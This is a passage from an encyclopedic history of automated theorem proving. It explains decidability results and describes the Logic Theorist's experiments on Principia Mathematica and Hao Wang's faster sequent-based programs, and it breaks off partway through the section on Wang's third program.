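# Automated theorem proving from the Logic Theorist to the Robbins conjecture

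## What a theorem prover does and what logic allows it to decide

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of logical and mathematical statements. The user supplies a statement in formal notation, usually with the assumptions from which it should follow, and the program searches for a chain of permitted steps from the assumptions to the statement. Such programs first ran in the 1950s and were among the earliest successes of artificial intelligence. By 1960 a computer had proved every propositional theorem in the opening chapters of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 1996 another program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years.

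Progress between those dates was very uneven, partly for reasons that logicians had established by 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Their results concern which classes of statement a mechanical method can always settle.

### Axioms, rules and proofs

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The axioms are formulas accepted without proof. A rule of inference produces a new formula from existing ones. The most common rule, modus ponens, produces B from the formulas A and "A implies B". A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is the last line of a formal proof.

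The simplest examples come from propositional calculus, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "implies" applied to whole statements. The version in *Principia Mathematica*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principia Mathematica* (1996) presents it, has five axioms and two rules: modus ponens, and a rule of substitution that allows one to put any formula in place of a letter, provided one does so wherever the letter occurs. "p implies q" is an abbreviation for "not p, or q". Three of the axioms are enough to prove that every statement implies itself. With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and → for "implies", the proof runs:

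1. p → (p ∨ p). This is the axiom q → (p ∨ q), with p in place of q.
2. (p ∨ p) → p. This is an axiom as it stands.
3. ((p ∨ p) → p) → ((p → (p ∨ p)) → (p → p)). This is the axiom (q → r) → ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)), with p ∨ p for q, p for r and ¬p for p, all at once; the abbreviation then turns "¬p ∨" into "p →".
4. (p → (p ∨ p)) → (p → p). Modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3.
5. p → p. Modus ponens, from lines 1 and 4.

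To check a proof, one compares each line with the axioms or looks for two earlier lines from which it follows by modus ponens. This takes no insight, only the matching of symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical method must by definition be able to recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules, so a mechanical method can also tell whether any given list of formulas is a proof.

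Finding the list is much harder. Nothing in the goal p → p suggests using p ∨ p to prove it. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), the logician Hao Wang traced the difficulty to modus ponens. To derive a goal B by that rule, one needs a formula A such that both A and A → B are theorems, and A can be of any length. A program that works backwards from B therefore faces infinitely many candidates for A at the first step. In the proof above, the A used in the final step is longer than the goal.

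### Truth tables, and why they stop short of "all" and "some"

Propositional calculus has a way to avoid this search. Each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false, so one can list every combination of truth values and compute the formula's value for each. The following table does this for ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, a theorem of *Principia* which means that if neither p nor q holds, then p does not hold.

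| p | q | p ∨ q | ¬(p ∨ q) | ¬p | ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | true |
| true | false | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

The last column contains only "true", so the formula is a tautology. The propositional axioms of *Principia* yield all the tautologies and nothing else, so the table shows whether a proof exists without a search for one. This makes it a decision procedure, a method that always stops and correctly answers whether a given formula is a theorem. Its weakness is the size of the table, which needs 2<sup>m</sup> rows for a formula with m letters.

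First-order logic adds individuals, relations and functions, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). For example, ∀x G(x) → ∃y G(y) means that if everything is G, then something is G. For a world of three named individuals, a truth table could still check this formula, because "everything is G" abbreviates "a is G and b is G and c is G". But a theorem of first-order logic has to hold in every possible domain of individuals, and some domains are infinite. For those, both the chain of "and"s and the truth table would be infinitely long.

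### Searches that may never stop

Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 shows that the usual axioms and rules of first-order logic can prove every formula that is true in all domains under every interpretation of its symbols. A program can therefore use a crude but universal method, which is to generate all proofs in order of length until one ends in the desired formula. The program will eventually find a proof if the formula is a theorem, but it may run forever if the formula is not, and while it runs, its output doesn't show whether the search is hopeless or just slow. Logicians call such a method a semi-decision procedure.

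Wang described one of the less wasteful versions, which goes back to the logicians Thoralf Skolem and Jacques Herbrand. It turns a first-order question into a growing series of propositional ones. A simplified form of one of his examples is ∃y∀z (G(z) → G(y)), which says that some y is G if anything is. If this were false, every y would have a counterexample f(y) that is G although y is not. For an arbitrary individual a, the first instance to test is G(f(a)) → G(a), and putting f(a) in place of a gives the second, G(f(f(a))) → G(f(a)). Neither is a tautology, but joining them with "or" produces one, because the second is true if f(a) is G and the first is true if it is not. The original formula is therefore a theorem, and two instances were enough to prove it.

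The sentence "if everyone likes someone, then someone likes everyone" is not a theorem. To test it, the procedure uses two functions, where f(x) is someone x likes and g(x) is someone x does not like. It compares formulas of the form L(s, f(s)) with formulas of the form L(t, g(t)), but no choice of s and t makes them match. A human reader can see this at a glance, while the procedure goes on trying f(f(a)), g(f(a)) and so on without end.

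One could handle this case by running a second search in parallel, for a small domain in which the formula fails. A domain of two people who each like only themselves is enough. For some other formulas, neither search ends. Wang's example is the claim that no relation has all three of these properties: nothing bears it to itself, everything bears it to something, and it is transitive, meaning that if it holds from a to b and from b to c, it also holds from a to c. The claim is true in every finite domain, so the search for a finite counterexample never ends. It is not a theorem, because "less than" on the whole numbers has all three properties, so the search for a proof never ends either.

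In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether there is a method that determines, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid. They called this the *Entscheidungsproblem* (decision problem). Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no such method exists. Proving this required an exact definition of a mechanical method, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, gave one based on an abstract computing machine. He showed that no such machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. He then described how to write, for any machine, a first-order formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints that symbol. A decision procedure for first-order logic would therefore solve a problem that no machine can solve. Adding more searches to the pair above may settle more cases, but no program can settle every case.

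Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, states in its modern form that any consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. Seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough for the theorem to apply. Adding the unprovable statement as an axiom does not help, because the enlarged system leaves another statement neither provable nor refutable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no such system with slightly more arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

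If a mechanically listable set of axioms proved every truth about the whole numbers and no falsehood, it would provide a decision procedure for arithmetic. For any statement S, either S or "not S" is true, so one could list the theorems until one of the two appeared. But addition and multiplication suffice to describe the steps of any computing machine, so a decision procedure for arithmetic would also solve Turing's unsolvable problem, and therefore no such set of axioms exists.

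The names of Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems can be confusing, because the two theorems are about different things. The completeness theorem is about statements that hold in every domain, all of which can be proved. The incompleteness theorem is about the whole numbers, whose truths cannot all be proved from any listable set of true axioms. It concerns provability in a given system, so it does not show that some truths are unprovable in every system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual axioms of set theory are more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. In 1960, Wang dismissed incompleteness as having little relevance to machines meant to prove the kind of theorems found in textbooks.

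### Decidable domains

The searches above are endless because functions generate new names without limit, such as a, f(a) and f(f(a)). Functions enter when a "for all" is inside the scope of a "there is". The AE fragment of first-order logic excludes this, since it consists of the function-free formulas that can be written with every "for all" in front of every "there is". "If someone likes everyone, then for everyone there is someone who likes them" belongs to it. With the quantifiers in front, it becomes "for all x and u there are y and v such that L(x, y) → L(v, u)". Only two names, x and u, can replace y and v, which makes four combinations. Putting u for y and x for v gives L(x, u) → L(x, u), a tautology. If the four combinations joined by "or" had not formed a tautology, the procedure would have stopped with the answer "not a theorem". Formulas whose predicates apply to one individual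 at a time, such as the formula about G in the previous section, also fit the fragment once they are rewritten to narrow the scope of each quantifier.

Some parts of mathematics are decidable as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Mojżesz Presburger with proving this for whole numbers under addition alone, and Alfred Tarski with proving it for the algebra of the real numbers and for elementary geometry. Tarski's two domains are connected because coordinates turn a statement about points and lines into one about real numbers.

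| Domain | A statement in it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional calculus | If neither p nor q, then not p | Decidable |
| First-order logic with one-place predicates only | If all swans are white and there is a swan, something is white | Decidable |
| AE fragment | If someone likes everyone, then for everyone there is someone who likes them | Decidable |
| Presburger arithmetic (addition without multiplication) | Every number is a double or one more than a double | Decidable (Presburger, 1929) |
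| Real algebra and elementary geometry | Some real number multiplied by itself gives 2 | Decidable (Tarski, 1948) |
| Full first-order logic | If everyone likes someone, then someone likes everyone (false) | Semi-decidable only (Gödel, 1930; Church and Turing, 1936) |
| Arithmetic with addition and multiplication | There is no largest prime | Undecidable; no listable consistent axioms prove every truth (Gödel, 1931) |

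The first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, but the corresponding theory of the whole numbers is not, even though the whole numbers are part of the reals. This is because no formula in the first-order language of real algebra singles out the whole numbers, so one cannot state in it that a number is prime or encode the steps of a computation.

### Decidable, feasible, mastered

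The decidability of a domain does not guarantee that any procedure will finish in a practical amount of time. A truth table for a formula with 100 letters has about 10<sup>30</sup> rows, and a machine that filled in a billion rows a second would need about forty trillion years to complete it. More efficient procedures can decide many such formulas quickly.

Undecidability means that no single method answers all of the infinitely many questions in a domain, but it doesn't rule out answering any particular one. Wang observed that a question in an undecidable domain is quite often easier to settle, even for a machine, than one in a decidable domain. For example, Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime is a few lines long, although the arithmetic used to state it is undecidable. If someone already knows that a statement is a theorem of a given system, the search for its proof must in principle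 end, whatever the domain.

Users of theorem provers therefore also want to know whether a prover has mastered a domain, meaning that it can settle nearly every problem of the kind people pose there, correctly, in practical time and without expert steering. A prover has partial mastery if it can do this only for some fragments of the domain. The problems people pose are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the formulas they could write down. A decision procedure is therefore not enough for mastery if it is too slow on that sample, nor is one necessary if the hard cases lie outside it. The sample also changes, because people pose larger problems once they have tools that solve the small ones.

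### *Principia Mathematica* as a test set

*Principia Mathematica* gave the early programmers a supply of problems. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell published its three volumes in 1910, 1912 and 1913 to defend logicism, the thesis that mathematics reduces to logic. They meant to define numbers in purely logical terms and derive the laws of arithmetic from logical principles alone. Their success is doubtful because they had to assume, among other things, that there are infinitely many objects, and many critics denied that this is a truth of logic.

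The dispute hardly mattered for testing a program. Chapters 1 to 5 of *Principia Mathematica* derive propositional calculus from the axioms, and chapters 9 to 14 deal with "all" and "some". In the propositional chapters, a note beside each line of a derivation records what justifies it. The problems were therefore already in symbols, and the machine's proofs could be compared with published human ones. Whitehead and Russell had picked most of the propositional theorems because later chapters needed them, so nobody could suspect that a programmer had chosen them to make a program look good. The book is less exact than it looks, however. Gödel complained in 1944 that it lacked a precise statement of its own syntax, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Whitehead and Russell often substituted into earlier theorems without saying so. A programmer had to state both the syntax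 and the substitutions explicitly.

It was also a rather easy test. Wang, who rewrote the axioms and definitions as further theorems to prove, counted about 220 items in the propositional chapters and 158 in those on quantifiers and equality. The longest propositional theorem has 36 symbols. *The Early History of Automated Deduction* describes the examples as simple, and Wang was surprised to find that all 158 items on quantifiers and equality fall within the AE fragment. A program could therefore prove the entire list without going beyond decidable logic. Whitehead and Russell had written the book for the sake of arithmetic, which begins only in the second volume.

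## The Logic Theorist, 1955 to 1957

The Logic Theorist was the first program to attempt the *Principia* theorems. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, wrote it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They wanted a working model of how people look for proofs, not a guaranteed method. *Allen Newell* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, dates Newell's use of computer simulation to study the mind from the autumn of 1955. In *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), Newell and Simon contrasted their program with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. It relied on heuristics, which are methods similar to those people use that often find a solution but do not guarantee one.

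According to Moews and Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), Newell began with a chess program after hearing a talk in 1954, and the group turned to geometry in October 1955. They soon switched to symbolic logic because a geometry program would have had to simulate diagrams and the way people see them. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* quotes Simon's later explanation that they used *Principia* largely because he had a copy on his bookshelf. He considered its system too outdated for their work with it to contribute to logic, but that was not their aim.

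### From index cards to the JOHNNIAC

Newell and Simon had people carry out the program's steps before they ran it on a computer. One evening in January 1956, they gathered Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them an index card. Some cards held the instructions for one subroutine, and others held the contents of the memory, such as the axioms. Each participant acted only when the routine one level up called for it. Simon recalled in his memoir, excerpted in *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the group proved its theorems. By May, such simulations had led him and Newell to expect the program to prove the theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*.

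The version they published that summer was in a notation that no machine could yet run, so the group devised a programming language for lists of symbols that grow and shrink while a program runs. In August 1956 RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC, produced the first machine proof. The machine performed about 15,000 operations a second and had 4,096 words of fast memory, plus 9,216 words on magnetic drums.

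Accounts differ on whether the program was already running at that summer's Dartmouth workshop, for which John McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence". According to History of Information, Newell and Simon demonstrated it there, but Moews and Shrager write that it was not yet completely running on any machine. The August date for the first machine proof supports Moews and Shrager's account.

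### Four methods and a list of subproblems

The user gives the program a goal and a list of formulas it may assume, such as axioms and earlier theorems. The program works backwards from the goal.

The Logic Theorist first tries substitution, turning a formula on the list into the goal. It may replace a letter with any expression, and it may replace "A implies B" with "not A, or B" or the reverse. Substitution alone proves theorem 2.01, (p → ¬p) → ¬p. Replacing A with ¬p turns the axiom (A ∨ A) → A into (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p, and ¬p ∨ ¬p is by definition p → ¬p. Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) that the program proved this theorem in about 10 seconds.

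If substitution fails, the program tries detachment, which is modus ponens in reverse. For a goal B, it searches the list for a formula of the form A → B and makes A the new problem. Taking A only from formulas on the list makes the search manageable, but the program misses some proofs.

Two chaining methods handle goals of the form a → c. Forward chaining looks for a formula a → b on the list and leaves b → c to prove. Backward chaining looks for b → c and leaves a → b. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) uses p → p as an example. Substitution finds nothing suitable. Detachment finds that p → (p → p) is an instance of an axiom, which leaves p to prove, but p cannot be proved because a single letter is not a theorem. Forward chaining then finds p → (p ∨ p) and leaves (p ∨ p) → p, which is an axiom.

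To apply any of the four methods, the program has to find which expression to substitute for each letter. A matching routine does this by comparing the two formulas part by part. For instance, to turn p → (q ∨ p) into r → (r ∨ r), the routine replaces p with r because these are the first letters of the two formulas. The program therefore never has to generate substitutions blindly and compare each result with the goal.

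Matching every formula on the list would still be slow, so the program first applies a similarity test. It describes each formula by its depth of nesting, the number of different letters and the number of places for letters. The substitution method then tries only formulas with the same description as the goal. For example, p → (p ∨ p) and q → (q → q) are similar by this test. The test excludes about nine tenths of the list, but it can exclude a formula that would have worked. Substituting p ∨ q for A in the axiom (A ∨ A) → A produces an instance with a different description, so the test would exclude the axiom if that instance were the goal.

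An executive routine coordinates the methods. It tries substitution on the original goal, then detachment, forward chaining and backward chaining. Whenever one of the last three methods produces a subproblem, the routine immediately tries to solve it by substitution and, if that fails, adds it to a list. After all the methods have failed on the original goal, the routine takes a subproblem from the list, with some preference for simple ones, and applies the same methods to it. Solving any one subproblem completes a proof of the original goal. The search ends without a proof when time or memory runs out, or when no untried subproblem remains.

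### A proof found and a proof missed

Theorem 2.45 is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p. For this goal, the list contained the five axioms and the 33 theorems that come before 2.45 in the chapter. The successful part of the search was short:

1. Substitution fails, because the goal is not an instance of any formula on the list.
2. Detachment finds theorem 2.16, (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A). Its right-hand side matches the goal if A is p and B is p ∨ q.
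3. The left-hand side, p → (p ∨ q), becomes a subproblem.
4. Substitution solves the subproblem, because theorem 2.2, A → (A ∨ B), is the same formula in other letters.

The finished proof runs in the opposite direction, from 2.2 through 2.16 to the goal. The program took 12 minutes to find it, presumably because it spent most of that time on candidates that did not lead to a proof.

The program stopped after 23 minutes without proving theorem 2.31, (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → ((p ∨ q) ∨ r), although its list contained everything the proof requires. Theorem 2.3 leads from p ∨ (q ∨ r) to p ∨ (r ∨ q), one axiom then leads to r ∨ (p ∨ q), and another leads to (p ∨ q) ∨ r. The program had to chain twice before substitution could succeed, and after the first round it had little information about which subproblem was worth pursuing. Every formula on the list that fits a subproblem generates another subproblem,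 so the number of subproblems multiplies with each step. This is an example of combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of candidate steps as a proof gets longer. Newell and colleagues saw its effect in the running times, which rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step.

### The British Museum algorithm

To show how much the heuristics saved, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the program with what they called the British Museum algorithm, an exhaustive procedure that would eventually prove every theorem. The name alludes to the idea that monkeys at typewriters would, given enough time, produce every book in the museum. The algorithm starts with the axioms. In each round it makes all permitted substitutions and replacements in the formulas it has so far, applies modus ponens wherever two formulas allow it, and checks whether the goal has appeared.

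*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* estimated that the first thousand or so theorems to appear would include only six from chapter 2. Its best guess was that the whole chapter might take a hundred million proofs and hundreds of thousands of years of computing. In 1958 Newell and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate of hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

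The estimates are rough, and the comparison also favours the Logic Theorist because the British Museum algorithm ignores the goal until it appears. Almost any method that started from the goal would do better. None of the 52 theorems in their main experiment contains more than three letters, so a truth table of at most eight rows shows that each is a theorem. A contributor to *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, a discussion on a mailing list for logicians, answered this objection by saying that truth tables would make the problem trivial but would not serve the purpose, which was to model how people reason from prescribed axioms.

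That is a fair defence of the Logic Theorist as psychology, but it does not show that finding proofs required heuristics. In 1958 Newell and colleagues claimed that exhaustive search was the only fully specified alternative, but Wang soon had a much faster program that needed neither heuristics nor exhaustive search.

### The 52-theorem experiment

Chapter 2 of *Principia* has 67 theorems, but the JOHNNIAC's memory limited the experiment to the first 52, up to 2.64. The program attempted them in the book's order. For each one it could use the axioms and all the earlier theorems, including those it had failed to prove. In 1958, however, Newell and colleagues wrote that the program stored each theorem once it had proved it. Under that design, failing to prove one theorem could keep the program from proving later ones. The proof of 2.45, for example, depends on 2.16.

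The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems, or 73%. Seventeen proofs took one step, using substitution alone. Nineteen took two steps and two took three, so the program used subproblems to prove 21 of the 35 theorems that it could not prove by substitution alone. About half of the 38 proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

More time would not have helped with theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, one of the 14 failures, because, as Newell, Shaw and Simon explained, the program's methods cannot prove it. The obvious proof starts from p ∨ ¬p and replaces ¬p with ¬¬¬p, since ¬p implies ¬¬¬p. The chaining methods only connect one implication with another, and p ∨ ¬p does not have the form "not a, or b". The axiom (q → r) → ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) would justify the replacement, but only after two applications of modus ponens. Detachment matches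 the goal with everything to the right of the main arrow, not with the p ∨ r at the end.

Limits on time and memory determined whether the program proved theorems such as 2.31. Moews and Shrager note that the 1957 paper does not seem to state those limits. The count of 38 proved theorems therefore depends on the machine and its settings as well as on the program's methods.

It also depends on what is on the list. Newell, Shaw and Simon varied the list for two theorems, with these results:

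| Goal | Formulas available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12, p → ¬¬p | Axioms and all earlier theorems | Proof in about 10 seconds |
| 2.12 | Axioms only | No proof |
| 2.12 | Axioms and theorem 2.03 | Proof in 15 minutes |
| 2.48, ¬(p ∨ q) → (p ∨ ¬q) | Axioms and all earlier theorems | Proof in about 45 minutes |
| 2.48 | Axioms and theorem 2.16 | Proof in about 15 minutes |

With the full list, 2.12 takes one step, because it is an instance of theorem 2.11, p ∨ ¬p, with ¬p for p. Theorem 2.03, (p → ¬q) → (q → ¬p), serves as a lemma, an intermediate theorem proved for use in later proofs. It reduces 2.12 to ¬p → ¬p, which the program can prove by chaining. For 2.48, the longer list tripled the running time, because it gave the program many more dead ends to explore. A program that kept every theorem it proved would therefore gain shortcuts but lose speed, unless it could pick out the relevant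 theorems. The similarity test was a first attempt to do this. Computing the descriptions before the first problem took about 20 seconds and saved about a third of the later computing time.

Newell and colleagues took the program's sensitivity to hints and to the order of problems as evidence that it resembled a human problem solver, because people also find a theorem easier to prove when they have just learned a useful lemma. But any program that draws on a list of earlier results would show the same pattern, whether or not it worked like a person. They acknowledged that they had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data, and they had no detailed records of people solving the same problems. Their more secure claim was that a definite set of simple processes can find proofs of this kind, which the 38 proofs show.

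### Running the code again

Some accounts say that a later version proved all 52 theorems. Moews and Shrager ran two versions whose code survives in print, but neither is the one that ran on the JOHNNIAC in 1957. The version published in 1956, which people had previously executed only by hand, proved 40 of the 52. The version that Stefferud rewrote for teaching, published in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963), found 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones, including a "proof" of 2.13 that relies on an invalid chaining rule. Neither version proved theorem 2.17, which the program had proved in 1957.

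Moews stopped both versions from taking on new subproblems after 50 attempts at substitution, so a higher limit might yield more proofs. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) reports an earlier run of the 1963 version, which produced 16 proofs from a different selection of 23 theorems with a tenth of the computing limit. No result from either version supports the claim about all 52 theorems.

The 1956 code needed repairs before it would run. One routine looped forever because it tried to replace a letter with an expression containing that letter. Moews prevented this by forbidding substitutions for letters in subproblems. The general remedy is unification, a method for finding the most general substitution that makes two expressions identical. Herbrand's doctoral thesis essentially contained it, but it became well known only through J. A. Robinson's work in 1965. The 1956 program also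 had no instructions for printing a proof, so it could only report that it had found one.

### Theorem 2.85

The program's best-known result lies outside the 52-theorem experiment. Theorem 2.85 is ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)), and the Logic Theorist found a shorter and more direct proof of it than the one in *Principia*. One short route, which is not necessarily the program's, uses only steps of the kinds it could take:

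1. q → (p ∨ q) is an axiom.
2. Theorem 2.06, (a → b) → ((b → c) → (a → c)), together with line 1 gives ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → (p ∨ r)).
3. By definition, q → (p ∨ r) is ¬q ∨ (p ∨ r). Another axiom leads from this to p ∨ (¬q ∨ r), which is p ∨ (q → r).
4. Chaining lines 2 and 3 gives the theorem.

Simon and Bertrand Russell had two exchanges of letters that popular accounts often confuse. In one, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3085* (2014), Simon sent Russell the report on the program on 2 October 1956, and Russell replied on 2 November that he was willing to believe that a machine could do everything in deductive logic. In first-order logic, a machine can find a proof of any provable formula, but it cannot decide for every formula whether a proof exists.

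Russell's most famous remark to Simon appears to come from the same letter. He was delighted that *Principia* "can now be done by machinery" and wished that he and Whitehead had known this before they "wasted 10 years doing it by hand". Man Without Qualities' *Bertrand Russell* (2015) gives this wording, which it takes from a history of logic.

On 9 September 1957, Simon sent Russell two more papers on the program, and Russell replied on 21 September. The Russell Archives summarise this reply as delighted too. Moews and Shrager repeat the story that Simon showed Russell the new proof and that Russell "responded with delight". The story fits the September 1957 letter better than the November 1956 one, though the archive's summary does not mention 2.85.

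Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the proof in a note dated 13 January 1958, with "L. T." as first author. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it, for reasons that remain uncertain. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the journal would not publish a paper with a program as co-author. Another explanation is that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable enough, a reason that could also apply to a paper written only by humans. The contributor to the logicians' mailing list had found both explanations and asked whether anyone knew the editor's exact reason.

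## Hao Wang's programs, 1958 to 1960

In the summer of 1958, Hao Wang wrote three theorem-proving programs at IBM's research laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York. The first proved every propositional theorem in *Principia*, including the 14 that the Logic Theorist had failed to prove, in less than three minutes of computing. O'Leary's *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving* (1991) treats Wang's work and the Logic Theorist as the first two major published works in the field.

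Wang had wanted since 1953 to do something more obviously useful than philosophy. In an essay reprinted in his *Computation, Logic, Philosophy*, he recalls that the Burroughs company hired him as a research engineer but would not let him use the only local computer. The 1958 visit to IBM gave him his first chance to program a computer, an IBM 704. He hoped eventually to have machines fill in the gaps in textbook proofs and regarded logic as the preliminary step.

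### Taking a formula apart

Wang avoided the guesswork of modus ponens, described in the first section, by using work that Jacques Herbrand published in 1930 and Gerhard Gentzen in 1934 and 1935. They had shown that anything provable with modus ponens can also be proved without it, using rules under which every line consists of parts of the formula to be proved. Logicians call such systems cut-free, after "cut", the general form of modus ponens in Gentzen's work.

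Each line of a proof in Wang's system has a list of formulas on the left and another on the right. With ⇒ between the lists, a line means that if everything on the left is true, then at least one formula on the right is true. The system has two rules for each of five connectives, depending on which side the connective is on, and one rule for recognising a finished line. Some of them, read backwards from the goal, are:

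- If "not A" is on either side, delete the "not" and move A to the other side.
- If "A or B" is on the right, replace it with the two separate formulas A and B.
- If "A or B" is on the left, write two new lines, one with A in its place and one with B. Both need a proof.
- If a line has no connectives left, it is valid when some letter occurs on both sides, and otherwise it is not.

Theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, took the Logic Theorist 12 minutes. Wang replaced the main "implies" with ⇒, which gives the goal ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p. The proof then takes three lines:

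1. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q. The "not" on the left disappears and p ∨ q moves to the right.
2. p ⇒ p ∨ q. The "not" on the right disappears and p moves to the left.
3. p ⇒ p, q. The "or" on the right splits into its parts. The letter p is now on both sides, so the line is valid.

This is a proof of the goal when read from line 3 upwards. Each step removes one connective, and the goal has only three, so the search could not have continued. The lines a rule produces are together equivalent to the line it was applied to, so no step can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one.

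The same procedure refutes formulas that are not theorems. The goal p ∨ q ⇒ p splits into p ⇒ p, which is valid, and q ⇒ p, which is not. The invalid line gives a counterexample, in which q, on the left, is true and p, on the right, is false. The method is therefore a decision procedure, like a truth table, but it also produces a proof when the formula is a theorem.

### Program I

Wang's first program had about 1,000 instructions. It read a formula of up to 72 symbols from a punched card, found the leftmost connective, applied the one rule that fitted, and repeated this until no connectives were left. It proved each theorem without using axioms or earlier theorems, and it proved the axioms the same way.

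Wang reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that the program took about 37 minutes to prove the 220 or so propositional items in *Principia*. Most of that time was spent reading cards and printing proofs. When the program printed only the theorems and the answers, the run took 8 minutes, and the computing took less than 3. The 52 theorems from the Logic Theorist experiment accounted for less than half a minute of computing.

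One of the 52 was theorem 2.31, (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → ((p ∨ q) ∨ r), on which the Logic Theorist had stopped without a proof after 23 minutes. Program I proved it in about six seconds, including printing. The program splits the two "or"s on the left to give three lines, one with p on the left, one with q and one with r. It then breaks up the right side of each line into p, q and r. All three lines are valid because the letter on the left also appears on the right.

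The procedure can still be very slow. Wang's example was a theorem with 13 biconditionals ("if and only if") joining the letters p, q and r. Removing a biconditional produces two new lines, so the number of lines doubles at each of 13 levels and the full proof has 2<sup>14</sup> − 1, or 16,383, lines. Wang estimated that printing the proof would take about five hours, although the machine could find the answer in less than 30 minutes if it printed nothing else. Memory was not a problem, because the program never had to keep more than 13 lines waiting.

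A truth table for this theorem has only eight rows, since the formula contains three different letters, but the time Wang's procedure takes depends on the number of connectives. He acknowledged that much faster tests for propositional formulas were possible, and three IBM colleagues were already programming one. He chose his own method because it produced proofs and he could extend it to "all" and "some".

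### The argument with Newell, Shaw and Simon

Not counting input and output, Program I proved theorem 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second, nearly 3,000 times as fast as the Logic Theorist. The difference between the two computers was much too small to explain this ratio. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that automatic procedures for producing proofs would need thousands of years to prove this theorem.

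Wang replied that they had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He wrote that one did not need a butcher's knife to kill a chicken, and that they had "failed even to kill the chicken" with theirs. He also preferred the word "strategy" to "heuristic", which he thought suggested an art of discovery when it often meant only a method without a guarantee.

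Wang was right about the feasibility of automatic proof. Gentzen had published his rules more than twenty years before the Logic Theorist first ran, and they led to a simple procedure that proved all the *Principia* theorems in minutes.

The two programs may not have been doing the same job. In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, the logician Martin Davis points out that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems and made no attempt at proofs in the style of *Principia*. The Logic Theorist did derive its theorems from the axioms. Wang found it hard to see why his proof of theorem 2.45 was any less acceptable. Mathematically he had a good case, since every line follows by an exact rule and the two kinds of system prove the same formulas. But his output does not show how to derive the theorem from Whitehead and Russell's five axioms.

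That was close to what Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to know. In 1958 they wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how a problem solver performs on given tasks, explain which processes people use, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. Speed does not count in a program's favour by this standard. Program I never has to choose between methods and never needs a hint, so it is a poor model of a person looking for a proof. Wang's results do not affect the psychological claims, which rested on the thin evidence described in the previous section.

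Wang expected readers to call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different. He suggested that the Logic Theorist's strategies would be better used in systems of logic without known cut-free rules, where a program would have to search using modus ponens. More than twenty years later, he complained that critics of artificial intelligence cited his work only to disparage Newell, Shaw and Simon. He thought the critics had missed the main result, which concerned the theorems with "all" and "some".

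### Program II

With his second program, Wang tried to have the machine choose its own theorems. The program first formed all 651 six-symbol formulas that use no letters other than p, q and r. It then combined pairs of these into about half a million candidate statements, tested each one and kept the theorems.

To exclude trivial results, the program ignored formulas that differed from others only in their choice of letters, and it skipped any pair in which one formula was a theorem by itself. These filters were far too weak, and the program stored about 1,000 theorems from the roughly 14,000 candidates it tested each hour. After a few hours Wang had so many theorems that he did not try to analyse them. The whole experiment would have taken about 40 hours.

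One theorem in the printed sample is ((p ∨ q) ∧ p) → ((p → r) ↔ r), where ∧ means "and" and ↔ means "if and only if". Since (p ∨ q) ∧ p is equivalent to p, this is a longer version of p → ((p → r) ↔ r). Wang proposed a further filter that would discard such variants. He also suggested calling a theorem "deep" if its statement is short but all its proofs are long. He admitted it was hard to find a mechanical test for which results would matter to later mathematics.

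### Program III and the quantifiers

The third program dealt with the 158 items on quantifiers and equality in chapters 9 to 13 of *Principia*. It added rules for removing "for all" and "there is" to the propositional rules. The program replaced the variable with either a name for an arbitrary individual or a numbered blank to be filled in later, depending on the quantifier and the side it was on.

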